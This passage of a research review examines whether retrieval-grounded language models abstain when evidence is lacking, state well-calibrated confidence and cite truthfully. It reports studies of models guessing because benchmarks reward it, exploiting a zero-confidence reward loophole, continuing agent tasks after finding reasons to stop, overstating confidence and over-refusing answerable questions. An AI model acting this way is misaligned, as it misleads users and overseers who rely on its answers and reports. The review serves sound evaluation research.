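Falling back on memory makes the most sense when a source is unverified and the model's knowledge of the subject is strong. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified claims against their own knowledge, though nobody had tested this against deliberate attacks. Wu and colleagues improved accuracy by using the probabilities the model assigned to its answers. But a general preference for memory would make errors like the PayPal one more common, because the model's knowledge there was older than the change.

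Neither rule gives the right reply in the four-answer example. Always following the source gives B without mentioning the doubt, and falling back on memory gives A, which is less likely. Sun and colleagues conclude that the balance between source and memory has to depend on the task. For a summary, the model should report the source and keep any objection separate. For a factual question, it should weigh the source against its memory and say when they disagree.

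Models need prompting to handle disagreement well, even when it is between documents. Cattan and colleagues judged that answers should present both sides when sources express conflicting opinions, prefer recent information when a source is out of date, and disregard misinformation. Given ordinary instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled only 36.2% of the conflicting-opinion questions properly. That rose to 73.3% when it first had to identify the type of conflict. But a model that looks for disagreement can also express doubt where there is none, and on questions where the sources agreed, its score fell from 78.4% to 74.7%.

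## Whether a grounded model admits what it does not know

Premise 4 is that a model abstains when the retrieved material is not enough to answer the question. Text search nearly always returns something, so a grounded model often receives passages that are on the right subject but do not answer the question. Researchers need a rule for deciding when the material is enough before they can measure how often the model abstains in such cases.

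### Relevant text and sufficient text

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule for deciding whether the text supplied to a model is sufficient to answer a question, and later studies have built on it. The supplied text, called the context, is sufficient if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in that text. A plausible answer must be of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory context is insufficient.

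Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error. In the question, the error's code, 404, is said to come from a room that stored the central database of error messages, and the task is to name the famous laboratory the room was in. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is sufficient to answer the question. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address or a deleted page is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention a laboratory.

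The CERN story is a popular legend, and sufficient context can be false. The rule does not refer to the right answer, so a system can apply it before anyone knows that answer. Under this rule, the document that wrongly places Corran Observatory in Kessby is sufficient for the question of which town the observatory is in.

A reader may combine several facts but may not add a missing one. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. Likewise, the example graph is insufficient to determine which country Ilse Marrow was born in.

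A yes-or-no label is too coarse for questions that the source covers only in part. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) considers such questions, where a model should answer the part that the source covers and abstain on the rest. If a model with that graph is asked where Marrow works and in which country she was born, it should name the observatory and say that it does not know the country.

### What models did with insufficient documents

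Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. They made the set difficult on purpose, for example by including insufficient contexts that mention a name from the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human label 93% of the time when given instructions and one worked example, and 87% of the time without the example.

They then used Gemini to label three larger question sets: 452 questions from FreshQA, which concerns facts that change over time, and 500 each from HotpotQA and Musique, whose questions require several facts. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of those from Musique. Adding documents made models more accurate overall but also made them abstain less.

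| Model | Abstains without documents | Abstains with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Retrieval is meant to let a model answer more questions, so a fall in abstention is not a fault in itself. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where it is reasonable for a model without documents to decline. Whether the fall is harmful depends on what models do when the documents don't contain the answer. The human-labelled set shows this directly, but only 52 of its pairs have insufficient context.

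| Model | Right, insufficient context | Abstains, insufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Wrong, sufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

Every model abstained on at least half of the insufficient pairs, so the missing information affected their behaviour. But Claude's error rate rose from almost zero to more than a third. On the larger sets, Joren and colleagues found that models with insufficient context tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts.

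The best models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly on the larger sets when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and some reflect labelling errors. In others, the model's memory supplied the fact that the documents lacked. Such an answer can be honest if the model makes clear which part comes from memory.

Rashtchian and Juan report a more dramatic result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The first percentage covers a whole question set, but the second covers only the questions in it for which the documents were insufficient, and those may well be harder. Showing how much harm the documents did would require Gemma's results without documents on those same questions.

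### Newer tests

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by giving nine models the same 1,188 questions with and without search. Half of the questions have no proper answer because they ask about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

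With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight lost about 2.5 points on average and gained more than 12 points in accuracy. The direction matches the earlier result, but the effect is small for most models. No search could make the unanswerable questions answerable, so the test does not show how models handle an answerable question when the search misses the evidence.

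Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents they were given lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the 300 questions whose documents contained insufficient evidence. Phi-4, the most cautious model, also refused 18.3% of the questions that its documents did answer.

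Systems that can search repeatedly did better in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026), which tested them with the supporting passages removed from the collection. A system that searched partly by similarity of meaning declined to answer 76.7% of the time and answered wrongly 12.8% of the time. One that searched for explicit combinations of words declined 82.8% of the time and answered wrongly 8.3% of the time. The paper suggests that when an exact search fails repeatedly, the model gets a clearer sign that the evidence is absent.

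Commercial products differ widely in how often they decline to answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a product from CustomGPT.ai declined 11.1% of questions, OpenAI's retrieval system 3.3% and Google's Gemini system 0.2%. All three were right on 97% to 98% of the questions they attempted.

A model can abstain often without recognising when information is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then again with the right option replaced by a wrong one. With the right option present, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions, the Claude models on 36.1% to 48.5%, and the Gemini models on about 6%. Removing the right option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points, so the models differed far more in how often they abstained in general than in how they responded to the missing answer.

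Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (*When Confidence Fails*, 2026) ran a similar test on 500 medical questions, replacing the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time, and the newer GPT-5 only 19.2%. The wording may have discouraged the better-informed model, because a question can contain all the necessary information even when the right answer is not listed. Neither of these multiple-choice tests involved retrieved documents.

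A cautious model can also decline questions it should answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly on every task with contradictory evidence, while many other models relied on one source and overlooked the conflict. But Claude also abstained on 25.9% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Premise 4 therefore holds only in some cases. Models often abstain when evidence is missing, but many still guess when the documents are on the right topic but don't contain the answer. The most cautious models also fail to answer some questions they could have answered.

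### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues' explanation starts with how developers score models. Under the earlier scoring rule, in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, an answer with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer costs 3 points, answering pays only above 75% confidence. At 60%, the model would lose 0.6 points on average. With no penalty, c is zero and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining.

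Most leading benchmarks have no penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that guesses whenever it is unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise similar one that always signals its uncertainty. Developers who train and select models for high scores will then favour guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few more hallucination tests will not change this, and that the main benchmarks need to stop penalising abstention.

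They say their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. When a search fails to settle a question, an ordinary benchmark still gives a model no points for saying so. This incentive to guess exists without added documents, so it does not by itself explain why adding them would make a model abstain less. A possible reason is that a relevant but insufficient passage improves a guess without making it reliable.

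A model might learn to answer whenever its confidence exceeds 25%. Without documents, its best guess on a question has a 5% chance of being right, so it abstains. A passage then narrows the possibilities until the best guess has a 30% chance. The model now answers, and is wrong 70% of the time. The passage was informative and the model's confidence is accurate, yet the user gets more false answers. A model with a 75% threshold would have abstained both times.

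Joren and colleagues suggest a less rational cause, that the mere presence of context may increase a model's confidence. Xie and colleagues point to the content of the documents. People write mostly about what they know and seldom record that something is unknown, and only 13% to 22% of the documents the search returned indicated that a question was unanswerable. The models abstained on 89% to 99% of unanswerable questions when all the retrieved evidence indicated that there was no answer, but on only 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support one. The researchers grouped the questions by this evidence after retrieval, so questions with many documents indicating no answer may also have been easier to recognise as unanswerable.

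### Signals that drive answering or abstaining

Experiments on models' internals support the idea that models abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, recorded how confident the models were, and then repeated the questions with that option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as those of the other predictors they tested, such as how easy the relevant facts were to retrieve.

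To test whether confidence causes a model to answer or abstain, researchers altered the confidence of Gemma 3 27B. They subtracted its average internal activity on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it worked on new questions made it abstain less, and subtracting the difference made it abstain more. The researchers did not supply documents, but the result suggests that anything that raises a model's confidence, including a passage that doesn't contain the answer, could make it abstain less.

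In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured whether a model leans towards answering or abstaining just before it writes its first word. They took its score for the most likely word that would begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word that would begin an abstention, such as the first word of "Don't know". A positive difference means the model leans towards answering. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using one set of questions without a definite answer and two sets of questions that came with passages.

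The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal activity carried information about the gap. But the models still leaned towards answering 27% of these questions. The researchers traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. Components in earlier layers pushed towards an answer, and those in later layers pushed against it, often too weakly to reverse the lean. Strengthening the later components hardly reduced these errors. Adding a small network that read the activity of all these components improved the decisions by 12.2 percentage points.

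Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, also continue despite evidence that they should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks where they could discover a reason to stop partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 found the reason and continued anyway in 17.5% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 28.1% and Kimi K2.5 in 34.0%.

A model that gives an unsupported answer is not necessarily being dishonest, even if researchers can detect a signal inside it that the answer is missing. The model may not use that signal, and the signal may not amount to a belief. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal state whether a passage answered the question. For two models, the classifiers ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones about 93% to 95% of the time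 on one question set, but the researchers decline to infer how the models use that information. Using a classifier to block one model's unsupported answers brought no clear overall improvement over leaving the model alone, partly because blocking an answer cannot replace it with a better one.

### Selective generation

A system could simply abstain whenever an automatic rater judges the context insufficient, but it would then discard every right answer that combines the documents with memory. Joren and colleagues' method, selective generation, also considers how confident the model is:

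1. The system retrieves documents and splits them into chunks of 1,600 tokens. A separate rating model checks each chunk, and the system labels the context sufficient if any chunk passes.
2. The answering model gives its two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, the system instead samples 20 answers and asks the model repeatedly whether they are correct.
3. A simple statistical model, fitted to earlier questions with known answers, combines the confidence with the sufficiency label to predict whether the answer is false.
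4. The developer chooses a threshold. Answers whose predicted reliability is above it go to the user, and the rest become abstentions.

The threshold lets a developer choose between fewer errors and more answers. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the developer would set it where about 75% of answers are right. Among the answers given, adding the sufficiency label to confidence raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points in the better cases. It made no difference for Gemma on Musique, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time overall.

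The method requires extra computation for every question, partly to run a rating model with 24 billion parameters. Checking chunks separately can also miss an answer whose parts lie in different chunks. Chen and colleagues built a check that needs much less computation, reading all the passages together in 36.5 milliseconds per question. Given two versions of a case, one with sufficient evidence and one without, it ranked them correctly 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model. Chance would give 50%, so both make many mistakes. Neither score is directly comparable with Gemini's 93% on the human-labelled set.

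### Training and prompting

Training a model to say "I don't know" can make it abstain less often. Joren and colleagues trained a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 examples, replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 where the context was insufficient. On Musique, the model's abstention rate fell from 11.8% to 2.2% after training, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Replacing the answers in randomly chosen examples instead did no better. By comparison, a model trained only on ordinary answers never abstained.

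This was one small model, and other training methods may work better. Chen and colleagues object more generally that rewarding a model for right answers and for abstaining when it would be wrong teaches it the limits of its own knowledge, but may not teach it to judge the passages it is given. They add that developers have to repeat the training for every new model and that later training can undo it.

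Prompting can make models abstain more often when they cannot answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a test of 100 questions with no context, in which GPT-4o never abstained by default and always did so when instructed. The older GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same instruction only 62 times. Xie and colleagues tested three methods on six models with search: telling the model to consider abstaining, showing it examples of good abstentions, and having it first judge whether the question was answerable. These methods raised correct abstention from 50.2% to between 60.2% and 63.4%, and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points on average. Some models lost more accuracy, including Llama 3.3, which dropped 5.5 points with the plain instruction.

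Prompting works much less well when a document contains a false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, Setiawan took a passage that named Tami Lynn as the singer of a song and changed the name to Anne Archer. The prompt included the altered passage and four others that did not contain the answer. The table compares five ways of handling abstention.

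| Method | Answers when the passage is misleading | Answers when the passages are good |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% |
| Told to abstain if the context is insufficient | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| Told to reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% |
| Also abstains if the answer conflicts with a confident memory | 13.3% | 33.4% |
| Also abstains if a passage contradicts a confident memory | 14.0% | 54.7% |

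When instructed to abstain, the models answered at most 1% of questions if the evidence was missing, but 41.6% if it was misleading, and 63% of the answers based on misleading evidence repeated the planted name. Comparing the answer with the model's memory blocked most of the false answers, but also many correct ones.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. By Joren and colleagues' definition, however, such a passage is sufficient, so a model that answers from it is doing what the prompt asked. The models could rarely have caught the error from their own knowledge, because they answered only 12% of these questions correctly without documents. A model that repeats the planted name may therefore be honest but misinformed. A stronger instruction to admit ignorance would not help a model that has no evidence that its answer is wrong, but a second, independent source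 could expose the error.

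## Whether stated confidence matches correctness

Premise 5 is that a model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Calibration matters whenever a model answers instead of abstaining, because a user who reads "90% sure" may act on the answer without checking it. A model that sincerely overestimates how much it knows can be honest but badly calibrated, and its users will still trust it too much.

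### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are right. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better on both measures.

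Suppose a model answers ten questions from memory with 40% confidence in each, and gets three right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.10. Each right answer adds (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.4² = 0.16, so the average Brier score is 0.22. With search, the model answers the same questions with 90% confidence and gets six right.

| | Confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score |
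|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 40% | 3 of 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| With search | 90% | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

In this example, search doubles accuracy but worsens calibration, because accuracy rises by 30 points and confidence by 50. An overconfident model's calibration gap is its confidence minus its accuracy, so search narrows the gap only if accuracy rises more than confidence. The model would have had a better Brier score, 0.25, if it had assigned 50% confidence to every answer.

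A model can have a low ECE even if its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. For example, a model that gets 60% of questions right and always states 60% confidence has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

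### Search tools and code tools

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ask whether all tools affect confidence in the same way. They distinguish evidence tools, which return information (such as web search and document retrieval), from verification tools, which test an answer or a step towards it (such as code interpreters and proof checkers).

Their pilot study tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups: without a tool, with instructions to use one, and after reinforcement learning had trained it to use one. They compared its average confidence only on questions it got wrong in all three set-ups, so that differences in which questions it failed could not affect the comparison.

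| Questions | Tool | Accuracy (no tool → instructed → trained) | Confidence when wrong (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 15.5% → 34.3% → 43.1% | 0.879 → 0.901 → 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7% → 22.4% → 27.4% | 0.859 → 0.911 → 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | Code | 12.2% → 4.4% → 18.2% | 0.968 → 0.915 → 0.868 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 63.4% → 48.6% → 77.0% | 0.971 → 0.913 → 0.890 |

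Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. The code-trained model was still 87% to 89% confident, on average, in its wrong mathematical answers.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message. A search seldom gives such a warning, and the passages it returns tend to share words with the question whether or not they answer it. The model may also treat the search itself as enough checking. This explanation is plausible, but the pilot didn't test it separately, and the two kinds of tool were used on different kinds of question. Telling the model to use code also lowered its accuracy on all the mathematics sets, so some of its drop in confidence may reflect trouble with the tool.

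Queries to a knowledge graph have features of both kinds of tool. Xuan and colleagues group SQL, the standard language for querying tables, with verification tools because a database rejects an invalid query. But a valid query can return the wrong fact without raising an error, as in the Marrow example.

The pilot measured confidence only on wrong answers, so it also doesn't show that search made calibration worse overall. After search training, the model's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.528. Without search, the model was right 15.5% of the time, so its ECE was around 0.72 if it was about 88% confident on right and wrong answers alike. By that estimate, search training improved overall calibration on Natural Questions while making the remaining errors harder to spot. On HotpotQA, the same method gives an estimated ECE of 0.67 without search, close to the 0.699 measured after search training.

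### Helpful, unhelpful and false passages

Small models that answer from retrieved text are usually badly overconfident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters three Wikipedia passages per question. Expected calibration error (ECE), averaged across four question sets, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the model and the search method. The main comparison does not include the models' results without passages, so it does not show whether retrieval improved or worsened calibration.

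A second experiment did isolate the effect of bad passages. Liu and colleagues gave two of the models a passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages, both of the same type. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, ECE rose by roughly a third, because the models made more mistakes but stayed about as confident. When the added passages were on topic but didn't contain the answer, or were unrelated to the question, average confidence rose.

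Retrieval can also improve calibration a great deal. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested models of about 7 billion parameters, Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones. They estimated confidence in several ways, including asking the model how sure it was and sampling 16 answers to find the share that agreed with the most common one. The table gives Brier scores. Those for stated confidence use the simplest of four prompts.

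| Confidence measure | No passages | Ten irrelevant | One good, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement, Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated, English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated, Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

When the researchers measured confidence by agreement, including one good passage among ten greatly improved calibration, because accuracy rose so much that high confidence was usually justified. Ten irrelevant passages made calibration worse on this measure, especially in English. The researchers had chosen these passages for their similarity to the question, so many were probably on the right topic but didn't contain enough information to answer it.

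However, Premise 5 concerns stated confidence, where the results are different. With all four prompts, in both languages, the Brier score for stated confidence was lower with ten irrelevant passages than with none. This is weak evidence that irrelevant passages help, because the scores with and without passages cover different sets of answers. Zhou and colleagues left refusals out of these scores, and the models refused much more often when the passages were irrelevant.

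Many of those refusals were unnecessary. Without passages, a Qwen model refused none of the questions it could answer from memory. It refused 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant passages, and none when given one good passage. Irrelevant text can therefore make a model overconfident in the answers it gives, while also leading it to refuse questions it could have answered.

Training a model to refuse did not reliably fix either problem. One method taught the Qwen model to say it didn't know the answers to questions it had previously failed. This raised unnecessary refusals with irrelevant passages from 35.5% to 67.8%. The version with the best Brier score in that condition, 0.189, had learned never to refuse. One of premises 4 and 5 can hold without the other, since a model may state its doubts accurately and still answer every question.

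### Overconfidence with knowledge graphs

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, measured calibration in systems that put paths from a knowledge graph into the prompt. They tested two older models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, on film questions (MetaQA) and search queries (WebQSP). The basic system's expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. The worst result was for GPT-3.5 on the WebQSP questions that need three links, where it was almost certain of its answers but only 3.1% were right, giving an ECE of 0.908.

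Their remedy, Ca2KG, prompts the model for an answer three times. The first prompt is ordinary. The second tells the model to assume its answer was wrong because the retrieved paths were poor, and the third tells it to assume it used good paths badly. The model then merges answers that mean the same thing and gives each a probability. An answer the model still gives under both assumptions gets a high score.

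With GPT-3.5, Ca2KG lowered ECE to between 0.055 and 0.196, and accuracy on the three-link WebQSP questions rose to 81.9%. The system kept most of that improvement without the two challenges, reaching 79.1% accuracy and an ECE of 0.213. The formula for the final score includes a term for how much an answer's probability varies between the three prompts, but the instructions require the same probability for all three. If the model follows the instructions, that term has no effect and the confidence is the share of the three answers that agree.

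The study doesn't compare graphs with text or with no retrieval, so it can't show that graphs cause overconfidence. Faulty answer keys may also exaggerate the problem on WebQSP, because a confident right answer is scored as a confident error when the key is wrong. But the results show that a model can be almost completely wrong about its own reliability even with true triples in its prompt.

### Frontier models with browsing

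OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025) became the usual test for models that search repeatedly. It has 1,266 questions with short answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Xuan and colleagues cite it as evidence that models with tools have higher calibration error than models without them.

Early search products varied widely in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, reports a calibration error of 9% for OpenAI's DeepResearch, which got 42.9% of questions right, and one of 53% for Perplexity's research mode, which got 22.6% right. DeepSeek's standard search product had an error of 66% and got 4.8% right.

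Later tests kept the questions the same and varied the quality of the search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) selected 830 BrowseComp questions, built a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and compared keyword search with a stronger search by meaning. *Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same questions. It kept keyword search but added an opening step that splits the question into about ten clues, searches for each, and gives the model the five most promising documents before the model starts its own search.

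| Model | Accuracy, weaker → better search | Calibration error, weaker → better search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 69.0% → 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 51.6% → 44.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 22.0% → 12.8% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 12.6% → 16.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 13.5% → 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.1% → 79.0% | 13.7% → 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4% → 76.9% | 7.0% → 4.0% |
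| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% → 90.5% | 15.7% → 7.6% |

The first five rows come from Chen, Ma and colleagues and the last three from Hamidi Rad and colleagues. Better search reduced the calibration error of every model except o3. That exception is doubtful, because Hamidi Rad and colleagues report quite different errors for o3, which fall from 39.1% to 32.7%.

These improvements may not mean that the models became better at judging their own answers. If GPT-5.5's errors were all due to overconfidence, its average confidence was about 99% with the weaker search and 98% with the better one, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed mainly because accuracy rose. With the weaker search, GPT-5.5 was also slightly worse calibrated than GPT-5, though far more accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, likewise found that the most accurate model was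 not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better.

Calibration gets worse when the evidence is harder to use. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the documents in the same benchmark into other languages. The agents searched more, but accuracy fell by roughly 16 to 23 points and calibration error rose. Their confidence did not drop enough to match the extra mistakes.

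All these tests compare one kind of search with another. To find out whether browsing helps or harms a frontier model's calibration, researchers would have to ask the model the same questions with and without browsing.

Even badly calibrated confidence can help rank answers. *BrowseConf* (2025) found that when web agents stated 90% to 94% confidence, the best of them was right only 53% of the time. But answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as average. A developer who has measured accuracy at each confidence level can convert a stated 92% into a realistic figure or make the agent search again, but an ordinary user sees only the stated figure.

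### Training for calibration

Ordinary training for search rewards right answers and ignores confidence, so a model loses nothing by always sounding sure. Calibration training adds a penalty based on the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of c, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

which is lowest when c equals p. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, saying "90%" costs 0.33 on average, while saying "60%" costs 0.24. The model does best by stating the true probability.

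The simplest reward gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts this penalty. This leaves a loophole, because any answer given with zero confidence scores 0, whether it is right or wrong. When Xuan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter model this way, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. They then changed the reward so that a right answer always earned at least 1 point and a wrong one never more than 0. With this change, ECE fell only to 0.303, but accuracy rose slightly, to 45.5%. A similar reward helped models that use code, though their ECE on AIME 2024 was still 0.573.

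*DualStake* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats confidence as a bet. The model wins its stated confidence if the answer is right and loses the same amount if it is wrong, with the stake limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. For Qwen2.5-7B, average expected calibration error (ECE) over eight question sets fell from 0.518 to 0.178, while accuracy stayed at about 37%. The best strategy is to stake the maximum on any answer that is more likely right than wrong, and the minimum on any other. The bet therefore teaches a model to separate good answers from bad ones more than to distinguish 60% confidence from 90%, whereas the Brier penalty favours exact probabilities.

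The same experiments show why ECE can mislead. Temperature scaling, a standard correction applied after training to make a model's probabilities less extreme, gave an even lower average ECE of 0.151. But its Brier score was 0.249 and its ranking score 0.538, roughly the same as assigning 50% confidence to every answer. Xu and colleagues also found that the simple Brier reward hardly reduced accuracy, unlike in the earlier result, so the damage from the loophole seems to depend on the model and the training set-up.

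*CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a Brier penalty with a reward for abstaining. During training, the model attempts each question several times, and abstaining earns more if the attempts that gave an answer were mostly wrong. Abstaining earns about 0.44 points if one answer was right and five were wrong, and loses about 0.44 if five were right and one was wrong. The combination deals with premises 4 and 5 together, although CalibraRL measures confidence by the average probability of the words in the answer, a number the user never sees.

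Liu and colleagues use worked examples instead of rewards. They selected about 2,000 of a model's own responses in which it judged each passage correctly before answering and stating its confidence. The examples follow three rules: ignore irrelevant passages, rely on memory if no passage helps, and rely on memory if the passages conflict. The last rule should reduce overconfidence, but it would make errors like the outdated PayPal answer more likely.

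| Training method | Models | Average ECE, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues, modified Brier reward | 3 | 0.47 → 0.24 |
| Xu and colleagues, bet on the answer | 1 | 0.52 → 0.18 |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, penalty and abstention reward | 2 | 0.35 → 0.24 |
| Liu and colleagues, worked examples | 4 | 0.41 → 0.30 |

Training therefore removed about a quarter to two thirds of the error. The studies used different questions and measures, so the table is not a ranking of the methods. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and their remaining errors are much larger than those of the best frontier models with good search.

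Better retrieval can reduce calibration error as much as this training does. Xuan and colleagues tested their search-trained 3-billion-parameter model on SimpleQA questions. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it answered 34.8% correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.610. With live web search, it answered 76.2% correctly, so its ECE would have been only 0.24 even if it had claimed complete certainty on every question.

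### Whether a model's internal state is better calibrated

A model that had an accurate internal estimate of its chance of being right but stated a higher one would be dishonest as well as badly calibrated. Some experiments suggest that models have more information about their accuracy than they report. Xu and colleagues asked for confidence twice, after the last search and again after the answer. The first figure was better calibrated, and the model's internal activity at that point better predicted whether the answer would be right. Altering this earlier activity changed the second figure much more than altering the activity at the end of the answer did. The model's final confidence therefore seems to depend largely on an estimate formed before it wrote the answer.

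*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after calibration training, a model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers. It concludes that the model already had the necessary signal and that training improved how the model put it into words.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a forecasting model's stated confidence with its accuracy. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. The model may have known its chances and overstated them, or the classifier may have corrected the scale of the model's confidence without finding a more accurate belief that the model was failing to report. The second explanation is possible because the researchers had fitted the classifier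 to past results, which tends to make its probabilities match outcomes, and it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than stated confidence did.

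## Whether citations and search reports are truthful

Premise 6 is that a model's reports of where its answer came from are truthful. For a grounded model, these reports include the citations attached to its claims and descriptions of its own work, such as statements that it searched the web or read a file.

A citation raises three questions, each harder to settle than the one before.

| Question | How to settle it |
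|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Open the link |
| Does it support the claim? | Read the relevant passage |
| Did the model use it? | Change or remove the source and ask the model again |

A reader with enough time and access can check whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. Checking whether the model used the source requires control over what goes into the model's prompt, so normally only developers and researchers can do it. In the gazetteer example, even a careful reader would find nothing wrong if the page exists and names Hallin.

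A citation can also be only partly wrong. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, had a category for links to pages that weren't the named source but still contained the information.

### Invented references and unsupported claims

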